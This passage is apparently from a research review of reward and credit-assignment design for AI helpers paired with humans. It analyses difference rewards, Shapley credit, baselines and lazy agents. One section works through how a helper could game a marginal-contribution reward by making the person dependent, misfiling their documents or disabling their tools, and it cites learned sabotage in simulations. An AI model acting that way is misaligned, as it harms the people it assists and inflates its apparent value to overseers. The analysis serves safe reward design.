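In the numerical example, the person's work is in the helper's effect set, because the person stands down if the helper takes over. Blanking out both the helper's work and the person's leaves a result of 0. The helper's credit therefore equals the team's result, which is 9 for waiting, 10 for assisting and 8 for taking over. This ranks the three actions correctly, but the credit no longer measures how much the helper added to what the person would have achieved alone.

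The blanked-out history can be impossible. A real person whose helper disappeared would carry on with the task, but this baseline has them doing nothing. Wolpert and colleagues consider this a strength, because the designer does not have to work out how the system would have developed without the agent. With a human partner, that would mean predicting the person's behaviour, which is the hardest part of calculating a baseline.

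However, the reward may be no easier to learn from than a shared one. Another of their theorems implies that learnability improves greatly when the effect set is a small part of the system, as it is for one agent among 168. But a person who watches the helper closely may adjust almost everything they do in response to it, so in a pair the effect set could cover nearly the whole task.

In the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues used a smaller effect set that included only the agent's own choices. This was reasonable because the agents hardly affected one another. If designers did the same for a helper, they would treat the human's behaviour as fixed and give the helper a reward of 8 for taking over.

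### Influence that passes through the human

Another approach keeps the human's reaction in the calculation but averages over what the helper might have done. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, study teams whose members act in a fixed order and can see what happened before their turn. An agent's credit is the team's result minus the result expected just before the agent acts, averaged over the actions it might choose and how the later agents would respond. If the helper moves first and currently chooses each of its three options equally often, this average is 9, so it earns 0 for waiting, 1 for assisting and −1 for taking over. As it learns to assist more often, the average rises towards 10, which lowers the credit for all three options by the same amount.

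If the team's result is the sum of its members' contributions, this credit has two parts. The direct effect is how the agent's own contribution compares with its average. The indirect effect is how much the agent's action changes the contributions of those who act after it. In the example, the helper's own contribution is 0, 1 or 8, with an average of 3, and the person's is 9, 9 or 0, with an average of 6.

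| The helper's choice | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 − 3 = −3 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 0 |
| Assists | 1 − 3 = −2 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 1 |
| Takes over | 8 − 3 = 5 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −1 |

A helper rewarded only for its direct effect would learn to take over the person's work. Including the indirect effect corrects this by subtracting the work that the person no longer does from the helper's reward.

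Deshmukh and colleagues estimate the indirect effect by repeatedly sampling what the later agents would do next and scoring these continuations with a simple model of the reward. When they trained teams of language models to write Python code, their method cut training regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, by 61% compared with a method that gave every agent the same credit. A designer can sample as many continuations as they want from a language model, but if a human acts second, the designer would need a model of how that person responds, and errors in that model would lead to errors in the credit. A reward model that adds up separate contributions can also miss work that is valuable only in combination, although Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of agents can help.

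Other researchers have measured how one agent affects an outcome through another agent, to judge responsibility. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system proposes a treatment, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI proposed treatment C and the patient did badly, but the patient would have done well if it had proposed treatment E. That may be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E and chosen something else.

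To tell these apart, they compare what happened with two imagined versions of events. In the first, the AI proposes E, and they work out how the clinician would have behaved. In the second, the AI does everything it really did, including proposing C, but the clinician behaves as in the first version. Any difference in the patient's outcome between the second version and the real events must have come through the clinician.

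The same method explains the two figures for taking over. Suppose the helper actually waited and the team got 9. In the mixed version, the helper still waits but the person stands down as if the helper had taken over, so nobody does the task and the result is 0. The effect that passes through the person is −9. The total effect of taking over instead of waiting is 8 − 9 = −1, which leaves +8 for the helper's own work. The helper gets this +8 as credit when the designer holds the human's behaviour fixed. That credit correctly measures the effect of the helper's own work but omits the −9 that passes through the person.

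In simulations, the effect through the other agent was often large. Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at simulated sepsis cases that ended badly and picked out single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set to one fairly high level, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone. The clinician was a computer model, so we can't infer from this figure how often real clinicians would react this way.

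It is also hard to estimate such effects from records of real cases, because different explanations can fit the same data. Triantafyllou and colleagues address this by assuming that chance affects each outcome in a known order, but their estimates could be far off when they assumed the wrong order. The effect through the human also would not make a good reward by itself, because assisting leaves the person's contribution at 9, the same as waiting, so the helper would earn nothing for assisting.

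### Using a baseline without changing the goal

So far, the baseline has been part of the reward that the helper tries to maximise. Many training algorithms instead keep the shared team reward as the goal and subtract a baseline only to make learning less noisy.

Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is the standard example. It trains a critic, a neural network that predicts Q, the team's total reward from the current moment onwards, for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit for action a is

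A(a) = Q(a) − Σ π(a′)Q(a′)

where π(a′) is the probability that the agent currently chooses a′, and the sum runs over all its actions. The other agents' current actions stay fixed. The credit is positive if the action is better than what the agent would do on average.

Subtracting the average does not change what the agent learns to aim for. Training of this kind makes actions with high credit more likely, and the average update is the expected value of ∇log π(a) multiplied by the credit, where ∇ stands for the change that results from adjusting the policy. Suppose we subtract a number b that is the same for every action. Since π(a)∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the subtracted part of the update is

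Σ π(a)∇log π(a)b = bΣ∇π(a) = b∇Σπ(a) = b∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the agent's actions always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Adding or subtracting the same credit for every action therefore has no effect on average. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) states that the baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's action.

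With an exact critic, COMA optimizes for the same goal as a shared team reward. In the example, Q is 9 for waiting, 10 for assisting and 8 for taking over, because the critic's prediction includes the person's later response. Holding the person's current action fixed does no harm, because they chose it at the same moment as the helper and could not have been responding to the helper's choice. Foerster and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the algorithm settles on a policy that no small change would improve. A larger change might still improve it, as with the Cleanup agents that got stuck under a shared reward.

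An inaccurate critic can teach the helper the wrong action. An error in the baseline is harmless if it is the same for every action, but COMA also takes Q(a), the value of the chosen action, from the critic. If the critic wrongly values taking over at 11 and assisting at 9, the helper will learn to take over, whatever the baseline. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) explains why such errors are likely. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, which keep changing during training, and the number of action combinations it must cover grows rapidly with team size.

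Their alternative, Dr.Reinforce, uses the reward at each step instead of a prediction of the whole future. It subtracts the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken at that step, then adds up these differences for the rest of the episode. If the designer doesn't know the reward function, a network can learn it from examples, which is easier than learning Q. In their experiments, this approach did better than other methods of the same type, especially with more agents.

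Castellini and colleagues also present a proof that their baseline leaves the average update unchanged. But the proof treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action. The sum includes baselines for later steps, which depend on situations that the current action can change, so the argument is sound only for the immediate reward.

At each later step, the agent's action comes from the same policy that the baseline averages over, so the difference is zero on average, whatever situation the agent is in. An action therefore gets no credit or blame, on average, for its effect on later rewards. If the helper claims the task at step 1 and the person has stood down by step 2, this method gives the helper no reason to leave the task unclaimed. COMA does not have this fault, because Q includes the later rewards.

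### Replayed and learned credit in simulated fires

Moghaddasi's wildfire study, in which a difference reward cut the burn score from 26.6% to 20.9%, also tested credit from a critic like COMA's. With the same training algorithm, the critic's credit gave a score of 27.0%, no better than the shared reward. The difference reward still gave the lowest score when Moghaddasi changed two rules, so that ground crews had to refill their water and could start firebreaks from burned ground. It scored 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

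To find out what was wrong with the critics, Moghaddasi replayed the fire to its end many times for each of an agent's 20 possible actions and compared the results with the credit the critics assigned. The four critics tested predicted more than 90% of the variation in the team's total reward, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A critic can predict the total well and still greatly misestimate an action's effect, because one agent's choice often makes little difference to a fire.

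The training algorithm rescales credit, so exaggerating every action's credit by the same factor would do no harm. But the critics made other errors. They ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these can do quite different things. They also gave credit in many cases where all 20 actions had led to the same result in every replay. During training, a critic receives only the outcome of the action the agent took, so it has to estimate the outcomes of the other 19 from other moments in the fire.

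Replay avoids this problem, as long as the runs with and without an agent's treatment share the same random events. When Moghaddasi let the events differ, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and nearly half of the measurements were negative even though no treatment in the simulator can make a fire worse. A designer who compared a person's results with and without a helper on different days would face the same kind of noise, and could not remove it by repeating the same random events.

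The replay is also limited to a single step and deletes only the treatment that an agent applied. It keeps the agents' movements, their teammates' treatments and the simulator's decisions about which treatments to allow. The simulator does not let an aircraft drop water when a ground crew is too close, so a crew can block a drop by moving. If the replay deletes only the crew's own treatment, the drop remains blocked in both runs, and the crew's credit for that step does not reflect the blocked drop. This is an inference from how Moghaddasi calculates the credit, and such blocking may have been rare. In 256 sampled cases, replacing an agent's whole action, including its movement, gave the same credit as deleting its treatment.

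The study is good evidence that a difference reward can improve a team's results even if the reward misses some of an agent's effects on its teammates. It is weaker evidence about cases where a partner reacts to the helper. The simulated firefighters could see the fire but not each other's positions, so none could hold back because a teammate was on the way.

### Removing one member of a language-model team

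In a team that communicates in writing, a designer can delete an agent's message and ask its teammate to try again, as Li and colleagues do with their Thinker and Solver. The second attempt provides a baseline that does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. If the Solver would have got the answer right without the Thinker's notes, the Thinker gets no credit for a correct answer, however good the notes were. The credit also reflects how the Solver responds to the notes, so the Thinker gets negative credit for notes that mislead the Solver.

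Li and colleagues got mixed results when they compared this credit with a shared reward. Under one training algorithm, the credit did better in 13 of 18 combinations of model and test and worse in 5. Under a second algorithm, it did better in 4 of 10 comparisons, worse in 3 and equally well in 3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The gains are also hard to attribute to the Thinker's credit alone, because Li and colleagues changed the Solver's reward as well. Removing the Solver would have left no answer to score, so they rewarded it for a mixture of its results with and without the notes.

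*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that a shared reward worked better than difference rewards. In the system, three agents each describe one region of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines the descriptions into a report. To calculate a difference reward, the fourth agent wrote the report again without one of the descriptions, and the agent that wrote that description received the difference in score. The reports scored 0.556 with the shared reward and 0.518 with difference rewards on a measure of whether they identified the right conditions. The shared reward also did better on every other measure, and again on X-rays from a second collection.

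Baba and colleagues suggest that the rewritten reports were a poor comparison. The fourth agent normally works from three descriptions, so when it gets only two, the drop in its score depends partly on how well it handles an unfamiliar situation and partly on how useful the missing description was.

This makes the credit a bad measure of each agent's contribution, but it should not by itself reward the wrong behaviour. The report written without an agent's description does not depend on that description, so by the proof above the baseline should not change the average direction of training, apart from any effect of rescaling the rewards. Noise is a more likely cause. Rewriting a report adds random variation, and Li and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline reduces noise only if the baseline is close enough to the best one. The training algorithm in the radiology study also already compared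 each report with others written for the same X-ray, so the shared reward already had a baseline and a second one could help less.

None of these teams included a human. A language model can attempt the same problem again with no memory of its first answer, but a person asked to repeat a task without the helper would remember the first attempt. If the person were given a different task instead, the designer couldn't tell whether the result changed because of the helper or the task.

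## Raising measured contribution by weakening the human

Suppose a designer avoids the mistakes described so far and correctly works out what the person could achieve without the helper. That baseline depends on the person's tools, information and skills, which the helper may be able to change. If the helper makes the person worse at working alone, its contribution will look larger.

In the numerical example, the person alone achieves 9 and the pair achieves 10 when the helper assists, so the helper's marginal contribution is 1. Now suppose the helper refiles the person's documents under a system that only the helper can search. The person alone would now achieve only 5, so the helper's marginal contribution rises to 5, even though the pair still achieves 10.

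The helper can gain even if the team does worse. If the new filing system also slows the pair down and the result falls to 9, the marginal contribution is 9 − 5 = 4. More generally, if the helper lowers the person's solo value by x and the team's result by y, its marginal contribution changes by x − y, so it gains whenever x is greater than y.

The 5 is accurate, and a manager thinking of switching the helper off this afternoon needs to know that the person would manage only that much without it. But if the designer uses this figure to calculate a training reward, the helper gets a higher reward by making the person more dependent on it.

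The same reward discourages teaching. If the helper shows the person a better method, which raises the person's solo value from 9 to 9.8 and the team's result from 10 to 10.3, the helper's marginal contribution drops from 1 to 0.5.

### Dividing the result fairly

The best-known rule for dividing credit for a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each member's credit is how much the result rises when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

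With two members there are only two orders. Let T be the pair's result, s the person's solo value and a what the helper achieves alone. The helper adds a if it joins first and T − s if it joins second, so its share is

½a + ½(T − s)

The person's share is ½s + ½(T − a), and the two shares add up to T. In the example, the helper's work alone is worth 8.

| Situation | Team's result | Person's solo value | Helper's marginal contribution | Helper's Shapley share | Person's Shapley share |
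|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper only assists | 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Helper weakens the person, team unaffected | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Helper weakens the person, team does worse | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The Shapley value halves the helper's gain from weakening the person, to (x − y)/2, but the helper still gains in exactly the same cases.

In the last row of the table, the helper's share rises from 4.5 to 6 even though the total shrinks from 10 to 9. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) argue otherwise in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a theoretical paper on training teams of language models. They reason that sabotage does not increase the saboteur's own share because it shrinks the total to be divided.

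The procedure Yang and colleagues propose is safer than this argument suggests. To find out how the team would have done without an agent, they replay the conversation up to that agent's first message and let the others continue without it. The replay therefore leaves out anything the agent did in that conversation to weaken the others. Any rule that used the same replay would have this protection, because it comes from where the replay starts. The replay would not remove damage from an earlier conversation.

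Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove a more general result. In their model, one contributor chooses between several ways of producing something, and a rule then divides the value among everyone involved. They require the rule to have three properties, all of which the Shapley value has. The credits must add up to the total value, anyone who adds nothing under any option must get nothing, and overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit when considered together.

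They show that any rule with these properties has to ignore the options the contributor did not choose, so it can give the contributor the most credit for the worst option. In their proof, the contributor can either produce something of tiny value alone, and get credit for all of it, or use a colleague's far more valuable work and get no credit.

A helper that has just disrupted the person's files is in a similar position. A fair rule divides the 9 according to what each member can do now. It cannot reflect that the person could have achieved 9 alone, because that was true only under the option the helper rejected.

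Doron-Arad and Mossel find that the conflict disappears if they drop the third property. For example, a rule can divide the total equally among everyone who could have contributed, which in a pair is the same as a shared team reward. The helper would then earn 5 if it assists and 4.5 if it disrupts the files, so it would assist.

Designers could instead drop the requirement that credits add up to the total. That requirement makes sense for dividing money, where paying one person more leaves less for the others, but training rewards don't come out of a shared budget.

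Some economists want a measure that reflects a player's power to do harm. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies a value that accounts for both the threats players can make against one another and the harm that carrying out a threat would do to the player who makes it. With two players, the usual solution gives each player half of the total, plus or minus half the difference between what the two would get if talks broke down. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) notes that each player therefore wants to raise their own fallback relative to the other's.

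This has the same form as the Shapley formula for two members. In a negotiation, however, a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. A helper whose reward depends on the person's actual solo value has to lower that value to gain this way.

### Shapley credit for language-model teams

To calculate Shapley values exactly, a designer needs the result for every subset of the team, or 1,024 subsets for ten agents. Li and colleagues note that this often takes too much computation with language models, so designers use approximations.

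*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents one such method, SHARP. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or using other tools. SHARP starts from the Shapley formula but removes only one worker at a time, which makes its credit a difference reward. A worker's credit is the score for the final answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the score after masking that worker's part and holding everything else fixed, including the other agents' behaviour.

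In addition to this credit, each agent earns a shared reward for a correct answer and a smaller reward for using its tools properly. With the model Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 across four tests, compared with 30.8 for the best rival method, which trained a similar team on a shared reward. On one test of questions that require several facts, the shared reward alone scored 47.0. Adding credit for only the planner raised the score to 47.6, for only the workers to 48.0, and for both to 50.8.

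The share of worker calls that harmed the result also fell, from 5.5% to 4.4%. But the researchers identified harmful calls with the same formula they used for credit, so a worker that made itself look useful by weakening the others would not have been counted as harmful.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Suppose the answer depends on one fact and two workers both find it. Masking either worker changes nothing, so both get 0 and so does the planner. If only one worker finds the fact, the workers' credits are 1 and 0 and their average is 0.5, so the planner gets some credit. This part of the reward favours teams with no backup. The shared reward favours having a backup, because it makes a correct answer more likely, and the tests do not show which effect was stronger.

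A shared reward would also limit a helper's incentive to weaken a human, but only if the team suffers. Suppose the helper earns α times the team's result plus β times its marginal contribution. Weakening the person then changes its reward by

β(x − y) − αy

If the person's solo value falls by 4 and the team's result by 1, this is 3β − α, so the helper does not weaken the person if α is more than three times β. If the team's result does not fall at all, y is 0 and no value of α is large enough to prevent the weakening.

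### Choosing when to measure the baseline

A helper can lower the baseline only if the designer measures it after the helper has had a chance to act. Suppose the task has two steps. At step 1, the helper can disable a tool that the person relies on. At step 2, it can assist or take over. Working alone, the person scores 9 with the tool and 5 without it.

A current-state baseline is what the person could achieve alone from the situation at step 2. A starting baseline is what the person could have achieved alone from the beginning if the helper had never acted.

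| The helper's choices | Team's result | Credit with a current-state baseline | Credit with a starting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool alone, then assists | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Leaves the tool alone, then takes over | 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Disables the tool, then takes over | 8 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

With the current-state baseline, the helper earns most by disabling the tool and taking over. With the starting baseline, it earns most by assisting.

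The current-state baseline causes this problem only if nothing penalizes the helper for step 1. A careful designer could compare disabling the tool with doing nothing at that step, predicting how the person would get on afterwards. The helper would then earn 5 − 9 = −4 at step 1 and 3 at step 2, for a total of −1, the same as with the starting baseline. The 5 cancels because it is added at step 1 and subtracted at step 2. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a similar penalty on side effects, in which the changes from step to step add up to a comparison between the final state and the baseline.

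In practice, the penalty for step 1 is easy to miss. Disabling a tool may have no visible effect until somebody needs it, so a designer who scores only the immediate result will record 0. Step 1 will not be scored at all if the designer measures contributions only when a task is finished.

Another way to count the first step against the helper is to divide credit among actions instead of agents. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat each action in a sequence as a separate player and work out what would have happened if some of the actions had been different. If the designer also works out how the person would have responded, this method gives −2 for disabling the tool and 1 for taking over in the last row of the table, which again totals −1.

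A starting baseline can still fail if the damage lasts longer than one task. Suppose the helper works on ten tasks and wrecks the filing system during the first, so that the person's solo value falls from 9 to 5 from then on, while the pair achieves 9 on every task. If the designer measures a new starting baseline before each task, the helper earns 9 − 9 = 0 on the first task and 9 − 5 = 4 on each of the other nine, for a total of 36, compared with only 10 if it had assisted properly.

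A recorded baseline avoids this because the designer measures it before the helper arrives and uses it throughout. In the same example, the helper would earn a total of 0 over the ten tasks for wrecking the filing system and 10 for assisting. Gao and colleagues also freeze the baseline before using it in their training method.

### Baselines for penalties and baselines for rewards

AI safety researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. One approach is to subtract from the task reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the world's actual state and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

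If the penalty's baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to prevent changes that people make. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a hungry human. Some agents with this penalty took the sushi off the belt to keep the human from eating it, which would have changed the world irreversibly. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that case the human would have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may undo its own useful work, a behavior called offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The agent then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase would have broken.

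The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there counts as normal, and the agent does not put it back. The 2018 paper favoured this baseline because it avoided both interference and offsetting.

For a reward based on contribution, the closest equivalent is the current-state baseline, which rewards the helper for disabling the tool. Using the current situation as the baseline stops an agent with a penalty from undoing its work, because that agent does best by staying close to the baseline. But a helper with a contribution reward does best by getting as far above the baseline as possible, so the same choice lets it earn reward from damage it has already done.

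A contribution reward does not lead to offsetting, the main fault of the second baseline. A helper that earns the team's result minus 9 has no reason to bring the result back down to 9. Even the starting state is a harmless baseline here, because if nothing has been done at the start, the designer subtracts 0 and the helper earns the team's result.

Stepwise inaction has since become less favored for penalties too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the stepwise penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start, and relying on the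 task reward to prevent harmful offsetting.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) consider offsetting an unsolved problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and add that doing nothing is not always safe. A self-driving car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. Suppose a driving assistant's reward is measured against a baseline in which it lets go of the wheel now. It would earn credit for preventing a crash at every bend, and more credit for taking the bend at a speed that makes letting go more dangerous. A better baseline would have the person driving from the start of the journey.

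### When a recorded baseline goes out of date

People learn and tasks change, so a recorded baseline becomes less accurate over time. A fixed error in the baseline does not affect which action the helper learns, but anyone deciding whether to keep the helper needs a fresh measurement. Designers can use the recorded baseline for training and a new one for evaluation.

An outdated baseline distorts training if the helper can influence which tasks the pair takes on. Suppose the records put the person's solo value at 9 for invoices and 4 for contracts, but the person has since become just as good at contracts. If the pair achieves 10 on either, the helper earns 1 for an invoice and 6 for a contract, which rewards it for steering the person towards contracts. The designer can prevent this by updating the records or by not letting the helper choose the tasks. But updating the records while the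 helper is at work gives it another chance to lower the baseline. The person could do the new test tasks with tools and files that the helper cannot touch, but this would not correct for any skill lost through lack of practice.

Naiff and Goel warn that when a penalty uses an old baseline, an agent might try to reverse changes it made long ago, after other people have made plans that depend on them. A helper that earns the team's result minus a fixed number has no such incentive.

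### Whether a helper would learn to do this

Many helpers could not exploit the baseline even if the reward allowed it. A helper that only suggests the next word in a sentence, for example, cannot disable anybody's tools. Training may also end before the damage raises the helper's total reward. In the ten-task example, wrecking the filing system lowers the helper's reward by 1 on the first task and raises it by 3 on each later one. Training on single tasks would therefore discourage the damage. With two tasks, the damage would benefit the helper only if reward on the second task counted for more than a third as much as reward on the first.

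But the helper does not need to understand the plan. It could misfile documents by accident at first, then do it regularly if higher rewards tend to follow.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a helper with a marginal-contribution reward learns to lower a human partner's solo value. The closest evidence comes from *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which trained AI agents to work with unfamiliar AI teammates. To find an agent's weaknesses, *ROTATE* generated teammates rewarded for the result they could achieve with an ideal partner minus the result they achieved with the agent. A teammate could increase this reward by doing well with the ideal partner or by doing badly with the agent.

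Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds in which either player could sabotage the team, which cost it a point and ended the game. The teammates learned to choose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the game's 341 possible situations. The researchers then changed the reward so that teammates also had to be able to do well with some partner from the situations they reached with the agent. After that, the teammates almost never chose sabotage.

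This shows that agents can learn to lower a result that their reward subtracts. But that result was the team's score with its current partner, not what that partner could achieve alone. The teammates were also meant to expose weaknesses, whereas designers would train a helper to be useful.

The sushi simulation offers some evidence about baselines. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping future tasks possible, including tasks that needed the sushi. Without a baseline, the agents took the sushi away from the human once per round on average. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, the average fell to zero. In a version that estimated the reward with a neural network, it fell from 0.64 to 0.05. The simulated human simply ate whatever arrived, so the agents were not working with a partner who could react.

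A direct test would train two versions of the same helper, one with a current-state baseline and one with a recorded baseline, and then measure how well people do after the helper is removed. It would need both versions because people can end up worse off alone for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Wang, Rahman and colleagues describe a robot chef that stops whenever someone comes too close, blocking the kitchen. It might have learned this from a reward for obstruction or from one that put safety first.

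## What a shared team reward fixes and what it leaves

A joint-outcome reward doesn't depend on who did the work, and it has no baseline for the helper to lower. The helper therefore gains nothing by claiming a task first or by making the person worse at working alone. The table shows how four cases from the numerical example affect an individual reward and a shared one.

| What the helper does | Change in its individual reward | Change in a shared reward |
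|---|---|---|
| Blocks the human instead of racing for the task | +4 (local reward) | −0.5 |
| Weakens the person and slows the pair down | +3 (marginal contribution) | −1 |
| Weakens the person without slowing the pair down | +4 (marginal contribution) | 0 |
| Teaches the person a better method | −0.5 (marginal contribution) | +0.3 |

When the reward is shared, the helper gets the most by teaching the person and staying out of the way. But if making the person dependent doesn't slow the pair down, the helper gets the same reward either way.

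The same indifference arises whenever working together scores the same as working alone. A shared reward can also give people less reason to make an effort, and it can be hard for an algorithm to learn from.

### Free riding

Suppose two workers can each work an extra hour. Each hour produces output worth 10, and the worker needs at least 6 to make the effort worthwhile, so both hours are worth working. If they split the output equally, each worker gets only 5 from their own extra hour, so neither works it. This is free riding, where a worker who slacks off saves all of their own effort but bears only part of the lost output.

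Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that a team cannot solve this problem just by choosing a better way to divide its output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, gives the proof. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ the effort of worker i, vᵢ(aᵢ) what that effort costs the worker, and sᵢ(x) the worker's pay. The team does best if each worker keeps adding effort until the extra output is worth no more than the extra cost:

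∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But each worker looks at their own pay and stops when

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) is 1, which means that worker i receives all of any extra output. Two workers can't both receive all of it if their pay has to add up to what the team produced.

This argument assumes that pay rises smoothly with output, but Border's full proof also covers bonuses and fines. Suppose one worker slacks off and lowers output by a small amount ε. At the best level of effort, this saves the worker effort worth about ε, so their pay must fall by at least that much to deter them. Nobody can see who slacked off, so each of the n workers must lose that much pay. The cuts add up to at least about nε, but the team has only ε less to share.

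The solution is not to pay out everything the team produces. In the example, an owner could pay each worker 7 if output reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. If one worker works the hour, the other gains 1 by doing the same. If either doesn't, neither gets paid and the owner keeps whatever they made. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, replied that such a contract may fail if workers dislike risk. Rasmusen also found that, among contracts that pay out everything, the most widely effective one punishes all but one worker when output is low.

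Most of this difficulty disappears for an AI helper, because a designer can reward every member for the team's full result and the helper does not dislike effort.

Designers sometimes subtract a penalty for effort, such as computing time, from the helper's reward. Suppose a helper works with one person, and assisting carries a penalty of 0.6 and raises the team's result from 9 to 10. If the helper's reward is based on the full result, it gets 9.4 for assisting and 9 for waiting, so it assists. If the reward is based on the average per member, it gets 4.4 for assisting and 4.5 for waiting, so it leaves the person to work alone.

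The human still dislikes effort, and the helper's reward doesn't change that. If the person stops working, a helper rewarded for the team's result will do the task itself, because earning 8 is better than earning nothing.

### Agents that learn to contribute little

AI agents can also end up contributing little even when effort carries no penalty. Researchers use the term "lazy agent" for a team member that learns to leave the work to others.

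One cause is that a shared reward gives each agent a weak learning signal in a large team. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a team splits its rewards equally, each agent's reward approaches an average as the team grows, and this average hardly depends on what the agent does. In a team of 100, an agent that earns a point adds only 0.01 to its own reward.

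But some sharing helps agents learn to support one another. In one of Radke and colleagues' test games, agents can collect a reward in one place only after an agent has visited another place, which has no reward. A single agent scored 25.2% of the maximum because it failed to learn that the unrewarded visit was useful. Two agents that shared their rewards scored 66.5%, because each could earn something for the visit while its partner was collecting. Larger teams brought diminishing returns, and their agents came to value all actions about equally.

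In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, teams of two and four did best. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river while the others picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them worked on the same stretch. A helper paired with one human should therefore be rewarded for assisting without losing much information about how its own actions affect the reward.

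Even with a shared reward, one member of a team of two can be lazy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of language-model agents solving mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent makes a plan, a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, and they take turns until they reach an answer. Both are the same model with different instructions, and training rewards every turn according to whether the final answer is right.

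After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what its partner had written, and the meta-thinking agent did most of the work. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one turn from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had a substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than its partner.

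The pair scored 75.0 on the 500 problems of MATH500 before this training and 74.4 after it. Instructions against trivial answers raised the score to 75.6. A fourth configuration, apparently trained with the researchers' own method, scored 78.4. The 0.6-point drop is only three problems, so these figures are weak evidence that laziness lowered the score. The change in influence is better evidence that one agent had stopped contributing. The two agents shared a reward, so the meta-thinking agent came to dominate without earning any individual credit for it.

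### How dividing by the number of turns favours short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training algorithm weights turns. It divides the update from each turn by the total number of turns so that long conversations don't count for more than short ones.

Suppose two attempts start the same way and both reach the right answer, one after 2 turns and the other after 6. At the point where they diverge, each would change the model by the same amount, Z, if its contribution weren't divided by its number of turns. With the division, the short attempt contributes Z/2 and the long one Z/6, so training reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation three times as strongly.

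More generally, let T_S and T_L be the numbers of turns in the short and long attempts, and let κ be the size of the long attempt's update relative to the short one's before the division. After the division, the short attempt's update is larger than the long one's by a factor of

(T_L/T_S)/κ

This is above 1 whenever κ is below T_L/T_S. In the example, the long attempt would need an update three times as large to make up for its length. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent took fewer turns than others, so the division favoured them when they succeeded.

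Zhang and colleagues write that the division also favours short conversations when both attempts fail, because the short one receives a smaller penalty. But under their formula the short one receives a larger penalty, because its penalty is divided by a smaller number. The push towards short exchanges should therefore come from the successful attempts, and its strength will depend on how often the agents succeed.

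Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps in different attempts. They also rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helped. Rewarding influence would be riskier for a helper that works with a person, because constant interruptions have a large influence on what the person does next even when they aren't useful.

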